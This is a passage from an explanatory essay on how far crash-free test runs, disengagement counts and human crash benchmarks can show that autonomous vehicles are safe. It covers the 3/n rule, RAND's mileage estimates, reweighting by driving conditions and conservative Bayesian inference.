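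Finally, the safety driver can take the wheel one street before a junction where the vehicle often struggles, drive through it and switch the system back on. Under California's former definition of a disengagement, a company could argue that this takeover did not count, because nothing had failed and safety had not yet required it. In an article on HackerNoon, the truck-automation company Starsky Robotics admitted that it could have switched its system on only when and where it performed best and then claimed very long runs without a disengagement, but it did not say that it had done so.

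Company reports were too vague to settle the matter. The law firm Fenwick (2020) found that many companies in California listed "planned testing disengagements", which could mean a deliberately induced malfunction or software so immature that the company expected it to need help. A full log would show manual driving that starts and ends at the same places on trip after trip. An outsider who has only totals can compare the vehicles' odometer miles with the miles driven automatically and ask the company where the rest were driven.

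The Saturday trip could be left out at any of these stages without anyone falsifying an entry. The company could report all 5,000 remaining trips honestly and still have tested its vehicles only on the city's easy trips.

### How much a few hard miles matter

The overall error rate is a weighted average. Suppose there are n kinds of driving. Write p₁ for the first kind's share of all miles and r₁ for the vehicle's rate of dangerous errors on those miles, and so on for the others. The overall rate R is then

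R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

The overall rate can differ between testing and deployment even if the vehicle drives equally well in both, because the shares p can change while the rates r stay the same.

A vehicle might make one dangerous error per million miles in ordinary driving and one per thousand miles in hard driving. A test without any hard miles would show an average of one error per million miles. If 1 per cent of the miles after deployment were hard, the vehicle would average 10.99 errors per million miles, with 0.99 from the 990,000 ordinary miles and 10 from the 10,000 hard ones. That is about eleven times the test rate, and 91 per cent of the errors would come from the hard miles.

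| Share of hard miles | Dangerous errors per million miles | Miles per dangerous error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2 | 500,000 |
| 1 per cent | 11 | 91,000 |
| 5 per cent | 51 | 20,000 |
| 20 per cent | 201 | 5,000 |

One hard mile in a thousand can double the error rate. A test program could unintentionally leave out that mile, for example by keeping its vehicles in the depot during the year's few worst storms.

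The result depends heavily on the gap between the two rates, which in this example is a factor of a thousand. If hard driving were only ten times as dangerous as ordinary driving, a share of 1 per cent would raise the overall rate by just 9 per cent. For human drivers, the known gaps are closer to ten than to a thousand. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. on weekends are 2.5 to 6 times the general average. But the gaps may be larger for driving software, because it may fail completely in a situation that its developers did not prepare it for, where a person could draw on a lifetime of general experience. A test that leaves out the hard miles can't measure those gaps.

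### Correcting the mix

If a company knows its error rate in each condition, it doesn't need to test in the same mix of conditions as the deployed service. It can reweight the results by multiplying each condition's measured error rate by that condition's expected share of service miles, then adding the products.

Weighting test results by the mix of miles expected in service corrects for tests that were too hard as well as tests that were too easy. Suppose a developer tests a vehicle mostly to find faults. It records 8 dangerous errors in 8 million ordinary miles and 2,000 in 2 million hard miles. The raw rate is about one error every 5,000 miles. For a service with 1 per cent hard miles, the weighted rate is about one every 91,000 miles.

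The method fails for a condition in which the vehicle never drove, because there are no miles from which to calculate an error rate. If the company never tested hard driving, its record is equally consistent with one error per million hard miles and one per hundred. If 1 per cent of miles in service were hard, the overall rate would be one error per million miles in the first case and about one every 9,900 miles in the second. Another million easy miles would not narrow that range. The company could estimate the missing rate on a closed course or in simulation, but its case would then depend on those tests rather than the trips.

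Chen and colleagues divided three counties into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres to compare where Waymo's vehicles and human motorists drove. They left out cells that had no human mileage data, which was harmless because those cells contained only about 0.01 per cent of Waymo's miles. A company can't leave out an untested condition in the same way if its customers will travel in it.

Reweighting also assumes that driving within each category is about equally hard. "Rain" might cover both drizzle during the test and downpours in service, and the calculation would then apply the drizzle's error rate to the downpours. Narrower categories reduce this problem, but each contains fewer miles. If 1 per cent of driving is hard, then even if the company's 25,000 miles were a representative sample, only about 250 of them would be hard, which is too few to divide among heavy rain, roadworks, dark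 junctions and other difficult conditions.

### Complaints about easy testing

California's public reports gave no such breakdown, and developers complained that this rewarded easy testing. In the worked example, two companies use the same vehicle, but the one that drove a fifth of its miles in hard conditions would have an error rate 200 times that of the one that drove none. If disengagements tracked errors, journalists would have ranked the company that drove in hard conditions far below the other.

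Fenwick relayed accusations that some companies had made their test miles easier over time so that the falling disengagement count would look like progress. He also argued that the reports discouraged companies from running tests likely to produce many disengagements, even safe ones, because they would look less ready than their competitors. Koopman argued that a company that begins testing in the rain will probably see its disengagement rate rise, although it has taken on a harder task and may be improving quickly.

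Starsky said its trucks might have several disengagements one week on a new highway with curves, construction and heavy traffic, and none the next week on a familiar route. Neither figure would show whether the system had improved. The company also said its miles per disengagement rose for several weeks after management made it clear that the figure mattered to investors. Then the chief technology officer rode along and found that the truck still had problems. The safety driver had stopped disengaging unless the truck threatened other traffic, believing that this helped the company.

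The Starsky episode is the best evidence because the company was reporting its own mistake, but it concerns the safety driver's restraint more than the choice of roads. The claims about easy routes come mostly from rivals who disliked the published figures, and the accusations that Fenwick relayed name nobody. They show that companies had a motive and an opportunity, but not how many acted on them. Some clearly did not, since Cruise made a point of testing in dense San Francisco traffic.

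The count could also make a company look worse than it was. Fenwick quoted the radio reporter Jack Stewart, who imagined a company that tests new, faulty software in California while running a smooth commercial service in Arizona, where it does not have to report anything. Its Californian figures would be a poor measure of the service that people use.

### Testing only where the vehicle will drive

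Developers can reasonably reply to much of this that leaving out some conditions is sound engineering if a company will operate only in the conditions it tested. A vehicle that will never drive in snow does not need to be good at it. In the formula, snow's share of the miles is zero both in testing and in service, so its error rate does not affect either sum.

An operational design domain specifies the conditions in which an autonomous vehicle is designed to operate. Aviation regulators likewise approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that they have no standard procedure for certifying a generic vehicle for every use. Starting with easy streets also exposes fewer people to a system whose faults the developer is still finding. Full Stack Economics described Waymo's move from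 the quiet suburbs of Phoenix to the city's downtown and the less dense parts of San Francisco as a step up in difficulty.

Waymo (2022) reports that, after simulation and closed-course tests, it drove more than 2.7 million autonomous miles in San Francisco in one year, in increasingly difficult conditions, before offering rides to the public. These conditions included night driving, various kinds of weather, dense traffic on Masonic Avenue, and the pedestrians and road closures of Valencia Street on a Saturday night. This is the company's own account and gives no error rates for each condition, but it was right to test the vehicles in the conditions they would face before carrying passengers.

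The reply works only if testing and deployment have the same mix of driving within the domain, as well as the same borders. A company might test throughout a city but send its vehicles mainly along wide avenues, because it has no passengers to take to particular places. That mix will change once paying passengers choose the destinations. Chen and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless miles clustered in commercial areas and on the routes between dense districts, while human driving was more evenly spread and included more residential streets. The northeast was the last part of San Francisco to open, and it soon accounted for a large share of the miles. The narrower version of the company's argument avoids this problem because it counts every trip that passengers order.

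The vehicle also has to stay inside the domain once a trip has begun. A company can decline to send a car out in heavy rain, but heavy rain can also start halfway through a ride. The vehicle then needs its fallback, which the 5,000 trips may never have tested.

With those conditions met, the second premise is reasonable for the tested service, though not beyond it.

### Where the reply stops

Companies usually expand beyond their first domain because their investors expect them to enter new cities and take on longer trips. They are then tempted to use the old record as evidence that their vehicles are ready for the new conditions.

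Waymo's crash reports show how much results can vary between cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 254 crashes in San Francisco and 134 in Phoenix between June 2025 and April 2026. It estimates that the vehicles drove 36.4 million miles in San Francisco and 46.6 million in Phoenix, which gives 7.0 crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.9 in Phoenix. The estimate allocates mileage by each city's share of Waymo's cumulative total, so it probably assigns too many recent miles to Phoenix, the older market. Allocating it by the miles Waymo added in each city in the first half of 2026 raises the Phoenix rate to about 4.5 and hardly changes the San Francisco rate.

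These crashes include minor ones and ones that other drivers caused, and human drivers also crash more in San Francisco, so the difference doesn't mean that the software drives worse there. But a company that had driven only in Phoenix would have badly underestimated its crash rate in San Francisco if it had expected the same rate in both cities.

Freeways require a different kind of driving because they have ramps and higher speeds but few pedestrians and no junctions with crossing traffic. Scanlon and colleagues found that crashes were less frequent on freeways than on other roads. Rear-end and sideways collisions made up at least two-thirds of the freeway crashes in police records, but single-vehicle crashes, head-on collisions, and collisions with pedestrians and motorcyclists were much more common among the fatal ones. A vehicle that has learned to avoid minor collisions on city streets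 may have encountered few of the situations that lead to fatal crashes at 65 mph.

An autonomous vehicle that has driven only by day faces more risk from other people when it starts running at night. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues measured human crash rates on surface streets in four counties in Arizona, California and Texas in *Do time of day and day of week matter*. Between midnight and 4 a.m., the rates were 2 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times at weekends. Drink and fatigue account for part of this increase. An automated driver can't get drunk, but after midnight it shares the road with more people who are drunk, and it would rarely have met them in tests during office hours.

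A test program that ran from April to October does not show how the vehicle handles snow, which covers lane markings and lengthens braking distances. Winter driving can differ from the test even on the same streets at the same hours.

Traffic can also change without the company expanding, such as when a city closes a bridge, adds a cycle lane or reroutes its buses. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the example of an autonomous car that takes a tunnel under a river because the bridge on its planned route has closed. The trip is still between approved places, but the domain's definition may not cover the tunnel. The same paper mentions a car built for US roads and imported to the UK, where vehicles, weather and road layouts differ from what its designers expected. That change is easy to foresee, but a bridge closure is harder to plan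 for because it can happen in the middle of an ordinary working day.

Some conditions are missing from the definition of a vehicle's operating domain because nobody thought of them. On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco, and many Waymo vehicles stopped where they were and blocked major junctions. A domain defined by streets, speeds, hours and weather would not have excluded that day. A company can reweight its record only for the conditions it has listed, so its error rate will not account for any it left out.

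### Comparing with people on the same roads

To claim that a vehicle is as safe as a human driver, a company needs a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers. Selection affects this benchmark too, because it is an average over roads, places and hours, as the vehicle's crash rate is. If the two averages weight these conditions differently, the comparison can make the less safe driver look safer.

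Suppose human drivers in a city have one injury crash per million miles on freeways and two per million on surface streets, and drive half their miles on each, for an overall rate of 1.5. A robotaxi that drives only on surface streets and has 1.8 injury crashes per million miles looks worse than human drivers when compared with their overall rate, although it crashes less often than they do on those streets. The same comparison makes a freeway-only robotaxi with a rate of 1.2 look safer than human drivers, who have only one injury crash per million miles on freeways.

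The assumed gap is realistic. Scanlon and colleagues calculated separate freeway and surface-street rates for five urban areas, and found injury crash rates 1.7 to 2.8 times as high on surface streets. They started with police records of crashes in 2023 and kept only passenger vehicles that were not parked. They counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because one crash can involve several vehicles and a robotaxi company counts each of its own that is involved. They used road names to sort the crashes by road type. Where a named road was a freeway for only part of its length, they checked whether the crash had occurred within 400 metres of the freeway section. For each area and road type, they divided the number of crashed vehicles by the miles people drove. Finally, they raised the figure for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32 per cent of non-fatal ones that police never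 hear of.

Location affected crash rates even more than road type did. The freeway injury crash rate was 2.4 per million miles in Atlanta and 0.7 in Phoenix. The researchers describe an automated vehicle with 15 fatal crashes per billion miles on Phoenix freeways. It would seem about average compared with Atlanta's drivers, but its rate would be more than three times that of Phoenix's drivers. A national average would also be misleading for cities such as Memphis and Boston. According to Waymo, drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes on surface streets at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston.

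Chen and colleagues extended the adjustment to neighbourhoods and hours, using the same formula to weight human crash rates by the robotaxi's shares of miles. This gives the crash rate that human drivers would have had if they had driven where and when the robotaxi did. The table shows their figures by time of day for San Francisco, where the human data date from 2016.

| Time of day | Waymo's driverless miles | Human miles | Human crash rate (average = 1) |
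|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a.m. to 6 a.m. | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.31 |
| 6 a.m. to 9 a.m. | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.66 |
| 9 a.m. to 3:30 p.m. | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.96 |
| 3:30 p.m. to 6:30 p.m. | 29.2% | 20.4% | 0.99 |
| 6:30 p.m. to 3 a.m. | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.25 |

Waymo's vehicles drove more in the evening, when people crash more, and much less during the safer morning. Adjusting for this raised the human benchmark by about 7 per cent. Adjusting for location raised it more. In San Francisco, the benchmark for police-reported crashes rose 38 per cent, from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. The later study of hours and weekdays made both adjustments, using detailed traffic data from the company Inrix, and its benchmark was 1.41 to 1.71 times the unadjusted one.

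All of these researchers work for Waymo, and a higher human benchmark makes Waymo's vehicles look safer, which is a reason to check the calculation. Outsiders can check much of it because the crash data and most of the mileage data are public. Feng Guo, a statistician at Virginia Tech, endorsed the approach in Waymo's announcement. The method doesn't always favour the company. For Waymo's earliest driverless miles in San Francisco, most of them in the Sunset, the adjustment lowered the human benchmark and so made the vehicles look less safe than an unadjusted comparison would have.

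Outsiders can't make this adjustment for an operator that keeps its mileage private. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types in driverless operation with the mix among human drivers. This requires no mileage data, but it can't establish how often the vehicles crash. Dividing crashes by total miles isn't enough for a valid comparison. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) stresses that geography, road type, operating conditions and the operational design domain must match too.

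Even the best benchmarks leave out some differences. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) objects that Waymo's fleet is modern, while the human average includes old cars without automatic braking or other driver assistance. This is a fair objection to benchmarks built from police records. However, Scanlon and colleagues list one study, based on insurance claims, that compared Waymo with drivers of the latest vehicles, though it did not separate freeways from other roads.

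Severe weather is harder to adjust for. Police record the weather at a crash, but Chen and colleagues found no data on how many miles people drive in such conditions, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. A company might have no test miles in a blizzard on Pittsburgh's bridges, and no human crash rate for comparison.

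## How much an unbroken run can prove about rare crashes

Suppose the company's log is complete and its 5,000 trips are a fair sample of those its customers will take. Then the first two premises hold, and the company has driven 25,000 miles without a dangerous error. The third premise is that 25,000 miles is enough to show that serious crashes are sufficiently rare for deployment.

The average American drives 25,000 miles in just under two years. Most drivers, including many poor ones, go that long without a crash.

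### The limit that a clean run sets

Call the event that the company is counting a failure, and let r be the chance of a failure in any one mile. Assume for now that r is the same for every mile and that the miles are independent, meaning that a failure in one does not change the odds in another. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ʳⁿ

The approximation is very close when r is small. A long clean run becomes less likely as the failure rate rises, and at some rate its chance falls to 5 per cent, the usual threshold for treating a result as too surprising to put down to luck. That happens when rn is about 3, because e⁻³ is 0.0498. So, with 95 per cent confidence,

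r < 3/n

Here, 95 per cent confidence means that if the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than one run in twenty of this length would be clean. It doesn't follow that the rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below 3/n, because that chance also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test.

For 25,000 miles, the limit is one failure per 8,333 miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the US research institute RAND, puts the rate of reported crashes among American drivers at 190 per 100 million miles, or one per 526,000 miles. The limit is about 63 times that rate. The table gives the chance that vehicles with various crash rates would complete all 5,000 trips without a crash.

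| Crash rate compared with human drivers | Expected crashes in 25,000 miles | Chance of no crash |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.005 | 99.5% |
| The same | 0.05 | 95% |
| Twice as high | 0.10 | 91% |
| 10 times as high | 0.48 | 62% |
| 63 times as high | 3.0 | 5% |

A vehicle as safe as a human driver is only about 1.5 times as likely to complete the run as one that crashes ten times as often. Someone who considered only these two possibilities, and at first thought them equally likely, should now put the chance that the vehicle is the safer one at 61 per cent.

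The record is even weaker evidence about serious crashes. The same report gives 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the limit is about 156 times the human injury rate and 11,000 times the human death rate. A vehicle a hundred times as deadly as human drivers would still have a 97 per cent chance of completing 25,000 miles without killing anyone.

Accepting lower confidence helps only a little. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50 per cent confidence for vehicle components. At that level, the upper limit on the failure rate would be one per 36,000 miles, still 15 times the human rate of reported crashes.

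The company could also count trips instead of miles. Its limit is then three failures per 5,000 trips, or one in 1,667. At that limit, a service that provides a million trips a month would have 600 failures a month, even though the risk may sound small to a passenger. The vehicle may fail far less often, but the 5,000 trips can't show that it will.

The calculation also assumes that the company fixed the start of the run in advance. If it restarts the count after every failure and announces the first run to reach 25,000 miles, any vehicle will eventually produce such a run. A vehicle that averages one failure per 8,333 miles would need about 159,000 total miles on average.

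### How many miles would be enough

Kalra and Paddock used the same kind of calculation to work out how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive. They asked three questions:

1. How many miles without a failure would show that the failure rate is no higher than a given benchmark?
2. How many miles would it take to estimate the failure rate to a given precision?
3. How many miles would it take to show that the failure rate is lower than that of human drivers?

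The first answer comes from solving the 3/n rule for n. The second relies on the fact that an estimate becomes more precise as failures accumulate. Estimating the true rate to within 20 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, failures. At the human death rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles.

For the third question, they assumed that the vehicles really are 20 per cent better than people and required an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The table gives the miles needed for each type of harm.

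| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show by a clean run that the rate is no higher than the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is 20 per cent below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. If the vehicles were only 5 per cent better than human drivers, detecting the difference in deaths would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that, at least for deaths and injuries, developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before putting the vehicles on sale.

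Their figures are more encouraging for crashes and injuries, where a clean run needs to last only a few million miles. The company would need about 315,000 five-mile trips without a crash to show that it matches the human rate of reported crashes, 63 times as many trips as it has. A large test program could realistically drive that far.

However, a test that allows no failures also rejects good vehicles. In 1.6 million miles, a vehicle as safe as human drivers would have three reported crashes on average and would have none only about one time in twenty. By 2015, Google's fleet had driven roughly 1.3 million miles and had been in 11 crashes, two of them with injuries. According to Kalra and Paddock, Blanco and colleagues compared that record with human driving and found signs of fewer minor crashes but could draw no conclusion about injuries or deaths.

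The RAND figures depend on assumptions that mostly make the task look easier than it is. Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as exactly known, although it is an estimate and changes over time. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, the year they used for their benchmarks. They also counted all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, because they were considering vehicles that could drive anywhere. Without motorcycles, the human death rate would be lower and the required mileage higher.

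Many crashes go unreported, and the report cites an estimate that would raise the human rate to 382 per 100 million miles. This correction favours the company because it puts the limit from the 5,000 trips at 31 times the human rate instead of 63.

The study is still part of the public debate. In December 2025 the security writer Bruce Schneier cited it in *AI vs. Human Drivers* while weighing two opposing views of driverless cars. A week later Koopman (2025) called the study dated in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, and listed reasons to distrust such calculations. One is that a company can choose a favorable human baseline, such as by counting only crashes that were mostly the driver's fault or only those that led to an insurance payment.

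Most of Koopman's points make the task harder than Kalra and Paddock supposed, though the growth of fleets has made it easier. By the estimate cited earlier, Waymo drove about 83 million miles in San Francisco and Phoenix between June 2025 and April 2026, a pace that would reach 275 million miles in about three years. But Waymo drove those miles with a service already open to the public, and the company with 5,000 trips is still deciding whether to open one.

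### Earlier limits from aviation and software

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft long before cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than 1.1 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but one failure would still be too few for a good estimate.

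Cars do not have to meet that standard. At 25 mph, the death rate with human drivers is 2.7 per ten million hours, a little above Butler and Finelli's threshold for "ultrareliability", one failure per ten million hours. At the same speed, the company's 25,000 miles took 1,000 hours, so the upper limit on its failure rate is much higher, at three per 1,000 hours. That is in Butler and Finelli's lowest reliability category.

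A developer could try to compensate for limited testing by extrapolating from a falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment, in which the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

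Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted models of this type to the 528 disengagements Waymo reported over 51 months. The better models predicted a median distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. The researchers consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a vehicle is safe, because the latest repair might have made the software worse and the forecast would not reflect that until the next failure.

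Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should expect after watching a program run without failure. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that the program survives a further period t after a clean period t₀ is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. Likewise, after 25,000 failure-free miles, the company has an even chance of a failure within the next 25,000. If it then provided a million five-mile trips a month, it would drive 5 million miles in the first month and have about a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so without a failure.

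The formula assumes no prior opinion about the vehicle's reliability, so it is too pessimistic if the engineers who built the vehicle have good reasons for confidence. Littlewood and Strigini allow for such reasons but show how strong they must be. In one of their examples, engineers want a program to have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but they can test it for only a thousand. They essentially have to believe that the program meets that target before the test begins.

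In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that the limit on what anyone can show about software depends on the system and the evidence available. They rejected some readers' view that the earlier paper had set a fixed limit. Cheaper computers had since made very long simulated tests feasible. As simulated testing increases, the doubt shifts from the length of the test to whether the simulator is realistic and whether the software that judges the results can recognise a failure.

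### Takeovers as early signs of crashes

The company can fairly reply that it counted takeovers rather than crashes. Takeovers are much more common, so going 25,000 miles without one is more impressive than going the same distance without a crash.

*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives disengagement rates for four companies, calculated from California's reports for December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo had 0.083 disengagements per thousand miles, Cruise 0.120, Pony AI 0.225 and Zoox 0.593. Even Waymo's rate was 44 times the human rate of reported crashes. A vehicle with Cruise's rate would complete 25,000 miles without a disengagement about one time in twenty, and one with Zoox's rate almost never would.

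Let d be the number of takeovers per mile and f the share of them that would have ended in a crash if nobody had intervened. The vehicle's crash rate without a safety driver, c, is then

c = fd

Since the clean run limits d to 3/n, it limits c to 3f/n. If one takeover in 50 would have ended in a crash (f = 0.02), the limit is one crash per 417,000 miles, which is 1.3 times the human rate of reported crashes. On this reasoning, 5,000 trips are nearly enough, since another 6,500 clean miles would lower the limit to the human rate.

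The reasoning depends on the first premise. Some crashes may happen without a takeover, for example when a vehicle swerves at a shadow and hits a parked car before the safety driver can move. If u is the rate of such crashes, the full formula is

c = fd + u

The only evidence about u is that no such crash happened in 25,000 miles, so the run limits u to one per 8,333 miles, as before. The tighter limit on c applies only if u is zero or close to it. The first premise, that every dangerous error leads to a takeover, makes u zero, so a company can claim the tighter limit only if it can establish that premise.

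The company also has to know f, the share of takeovers that would otherwise have ended in a crash, and it cannot calculate f from a run without takeovers. It would have to estimate f from takeovers in earlier tests, perhaps by counterfactual simulation. Such estimates vary widely. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives an upper figure of one in 12, which would put the limit for the 5,000 trips at 5.3 times the human rate.

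The share has to come from takeovers counted by the same rule used for the run. Waymo's much lower share in Arizona is unsuitable because it covered every time the system was switched off, and no company could complete 5,000 trips without that happening.

A small number of earlier takeovers will in any case give a poor estimate of what share would have ended in a crash. If the company reviewed 100 takeovers and found that two would have ended in one, its best estimate would be one in 50, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would extend from about one in 410 to one in 14.

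Even an accurate estimate of the share of takeovers that prevented a crash can go out of date, because engineers tend to fix the most frequent faults first, and these may be the harmless ones. For example, an early version of the software might have 500 takeovers per million miles, ten of which prevented a crash. A year later, it might have 25, five of which prevented a crash. Takeovers have fallen by 95 per cent but potential crashes by only half, so the share has risen from one in 50 to one in five.

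If the company still used a ratio of one in 50, it would estimate 0.5 crashes per million miles, about a quarter of the human rate. The true rate is 5 per million, or 2.6 times the human rate. This vehicle would also complete the 25,000-mile run without a takeover more than half the time.

The safety drivers may change as well. Zhao and colleagues expect that as the software improves, drivers will trust it more, watch the traffic less closely and become less able to take over when they need to. That would reduce the number of takeovers without making the vehicle any safer.

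The reply therefore works best for a company that has recently measured f on nearly the same software, with the same drivers and rules, and has good evidence that sudden crashes without a takeover are very rare. Most of that company's case then comes from the measurement and the crash evidence rather than from the unbroken run.

### Starting from what engineers already know

The 3/n rule doesn't account for what engineers learned about the vehicle before the first trip by inspecting the design, running simulations and testing the parts. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. Before the test, the engineers state how likely they consider each possible failure rate. These probabilities are called the prior, and the engineers use Bayes' theorem to update them with the test results.

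Choosing the prior is difficult. Statisticians often pick a mathematically convenient curve, which can build in unjustified assumptions. Many failures would eventually outweigh a bad choice, but when a test produces few or none, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior.

Zhao and colleagues developed a more cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers supply only their confidence, θ, that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal, ε, and a minimum failure rate that no vehicle can beat, since even a car that drives perfectly can have a tyre burst. Infinitely many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that leads to the lowest final confidence in the vehicle.

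For a run without failures, this worst case is simple. It puts the probability θ on a vehicle that exactly meets the goal and the remaining probability on one that is barely worse than the rate the company wants to rule out. If b is that rate, the odds in the vehicle's favour after n clean miles are

θ/(1 − θ) × exp((b − ε)n)

where exp(x) means e to the power of x. The first part is the odds before the test, and the second is the contribution of the clean miles.

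In the researchers' main example, the company wants to be 95 per cent confident that its vehicles cause deaths no more often than human drivers. It is already 90 per cent confident that it has met its engineering goal, a death rate one hundredth of the human one. The odds start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double them. That takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure.

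A company that starts with 10 per cent confidence has odds of 1 to 9 and has to multiply them by 171. To do that, it needs 476 million miles, more than the 275 million that RAND calculated.

For the company with the 5,000 trips, the saving makes little difference. If it was 90 per cent confident of meeting its goal for deaths before the run, it should be 90.002 per cent confident afterwards. For crashes, with a goal of one hundredth of the human rate, the same method raises its confidence from 90 per cent to 90.4 per cent. To finish at 95 per cent, the company would have to start at 94.8 per cent. If it started at 90 per cent, it would need about 400,000 clean miles, or 80,000 trips, to reach 95.

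The argument then depends on what justifies the initial 90 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on safety subsystems, relatively simple programs that can bring the vehicle to a safe stop and do not rely on machine learning. Engineers can check these by conventional methods. But Zhao and colleagues concede that nobody has solved the problem of justifying prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from autonomous vehicles.

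The method helps more where the stakes are lower. For a vehicle that inspects offshore rigs, the researchers set a goal of one failure per 10,000 miles and wanted to show that the rate was no higher than one per 1,000. With 90 per cent initial confidence, fewer than 1,000 clean miles would be enough, while the RAND method would require two to three times as many. A 2020 follow-up, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, also found that limited prior knowledge can support useful conservative claims.

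Because the method is cautious, it can require far more driving than classical statistics when deaths occur. To show a death rate 20 per cent below the human one after 43 deaths, it requires about 79 billion miles, even with 90 per cent initial confidence, while classical statistics requires about 5 billion. The method also never supports a claim of safety beyond the engineering goal, however far the vehicles drive, because the engineers gave no reason to believe in anything better.

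### Miles that are not separate tests

All these calculations treat every mile as an independent test with the same chance of failure. Zhao and colleagues accept this as a useful approximation but note that it may not hold, because the software changes and because road conditions, such as rain, tend to persist from one mile to the next.

A clean run can be much more likely when failures cluster in rare conditions. If a company's vehicles fail once per 8,333 miles on average and the failures are spread evenly, the company has a 5 per cent chance of making 100 trips a day for 50 days without a failure. If the vehicles instead fail only when low sun shines on a wet road, which happens on one day in a hundred, and on those days fail once per 83 miles on average, the overall rate is the same. But the chance of a clean run is now 61 per cent, nearly all of which comes from the chance that none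 of the 50 days has these conditions.

For that fault, the company has run 50 tests, not 5,000. Fifty clean days show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that days that would trigger the fault make up less than about 6 per cent of all days, or 21 days a year. A larger fleet could complete the 5,000 trips in ten days, but the chance of missing the fault would rise to 90 per cent. Even if the company chose its days at random, it could still have too few of them.

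Vehicles that run the same software share its faults, so a second vehicle on the same street at the same hour adds little new information. The San Francisco power cut, for example, stopped many of Waymo's vehicles on a single evening. Repeated trips also add little, because a vehicle that handles a junction well on its first hundred visits will probably do so on the next hundred in similar traffic.

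Statisticians can drop the assumption that tests are independent, but they then have to model how the tests depend on each other. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, add a second unknown to the conservative method, the chance that a test fails if the previous one failed. Engineers then also have to state how confident they are that failures cluster or tend to be spread out, and a record with no failures gives them little help in deciding.

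### Many rare hazards

A clean run is good evidence against a single common fault, but much weaker evidence against many different faults that each rarely appear. A vehicle might mishandle a mattress on the road, a horse at a crossing, a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and hundreds of other things that most drivers seldom encounter.

Suppose there are 1,000 such hazards, and a vehicle meets each of them once per 100 million miles and crashes every time. Each hazard adds little risk by itself, but together they cause one crash per 100,000 miles, more than five times the human rate of reported crashes. The vehicle would still have a 78 per cent chance of completing 25,000 miles without meeting any of them.

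The 3/n limit still holds when crashes have many causes, because it applies to the total failure rate. However, the number of causes affects how much risk each repair removes. If one fault caused all the crashes, the first crash would expose it and one repair would remove all the risk, but with 1,000 equally rare faults, each repair would remove only a thousandth of it.

Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time. A car driving nonstop at 25 mph would cover about 1.1 billion miles in that time. They explain that testing exposes frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In their own data from a command and control system, testers had to run the program nearly 12 times as long to make the average time between failures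 3.6 times as long.

The same thing would happen to the vehicle with 1,000 hazards. If engineers permanently fixed each one the first time a vehicle encountered it, about 370 would remain after 100 million miles, which is 4,000 times the distance the company has driven. The vehicle would still crash at nearly twice the human rate.

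## What changes when the safety driver leaves, the software is updated and the fleet grows

The fourth premise is that the deployed system will perform as well as the tested one. But after deployment, the safety driver is gone, engineers keep changing the software, and the fleet grows.

### What the safety driver hides

A safety driver may take over many times during a crash-free run to prevent collisions, so a crash-free record measures the vehicle and the driver together. It is easy to mistake for a disengagement-free record, in which the driver never had to take over.

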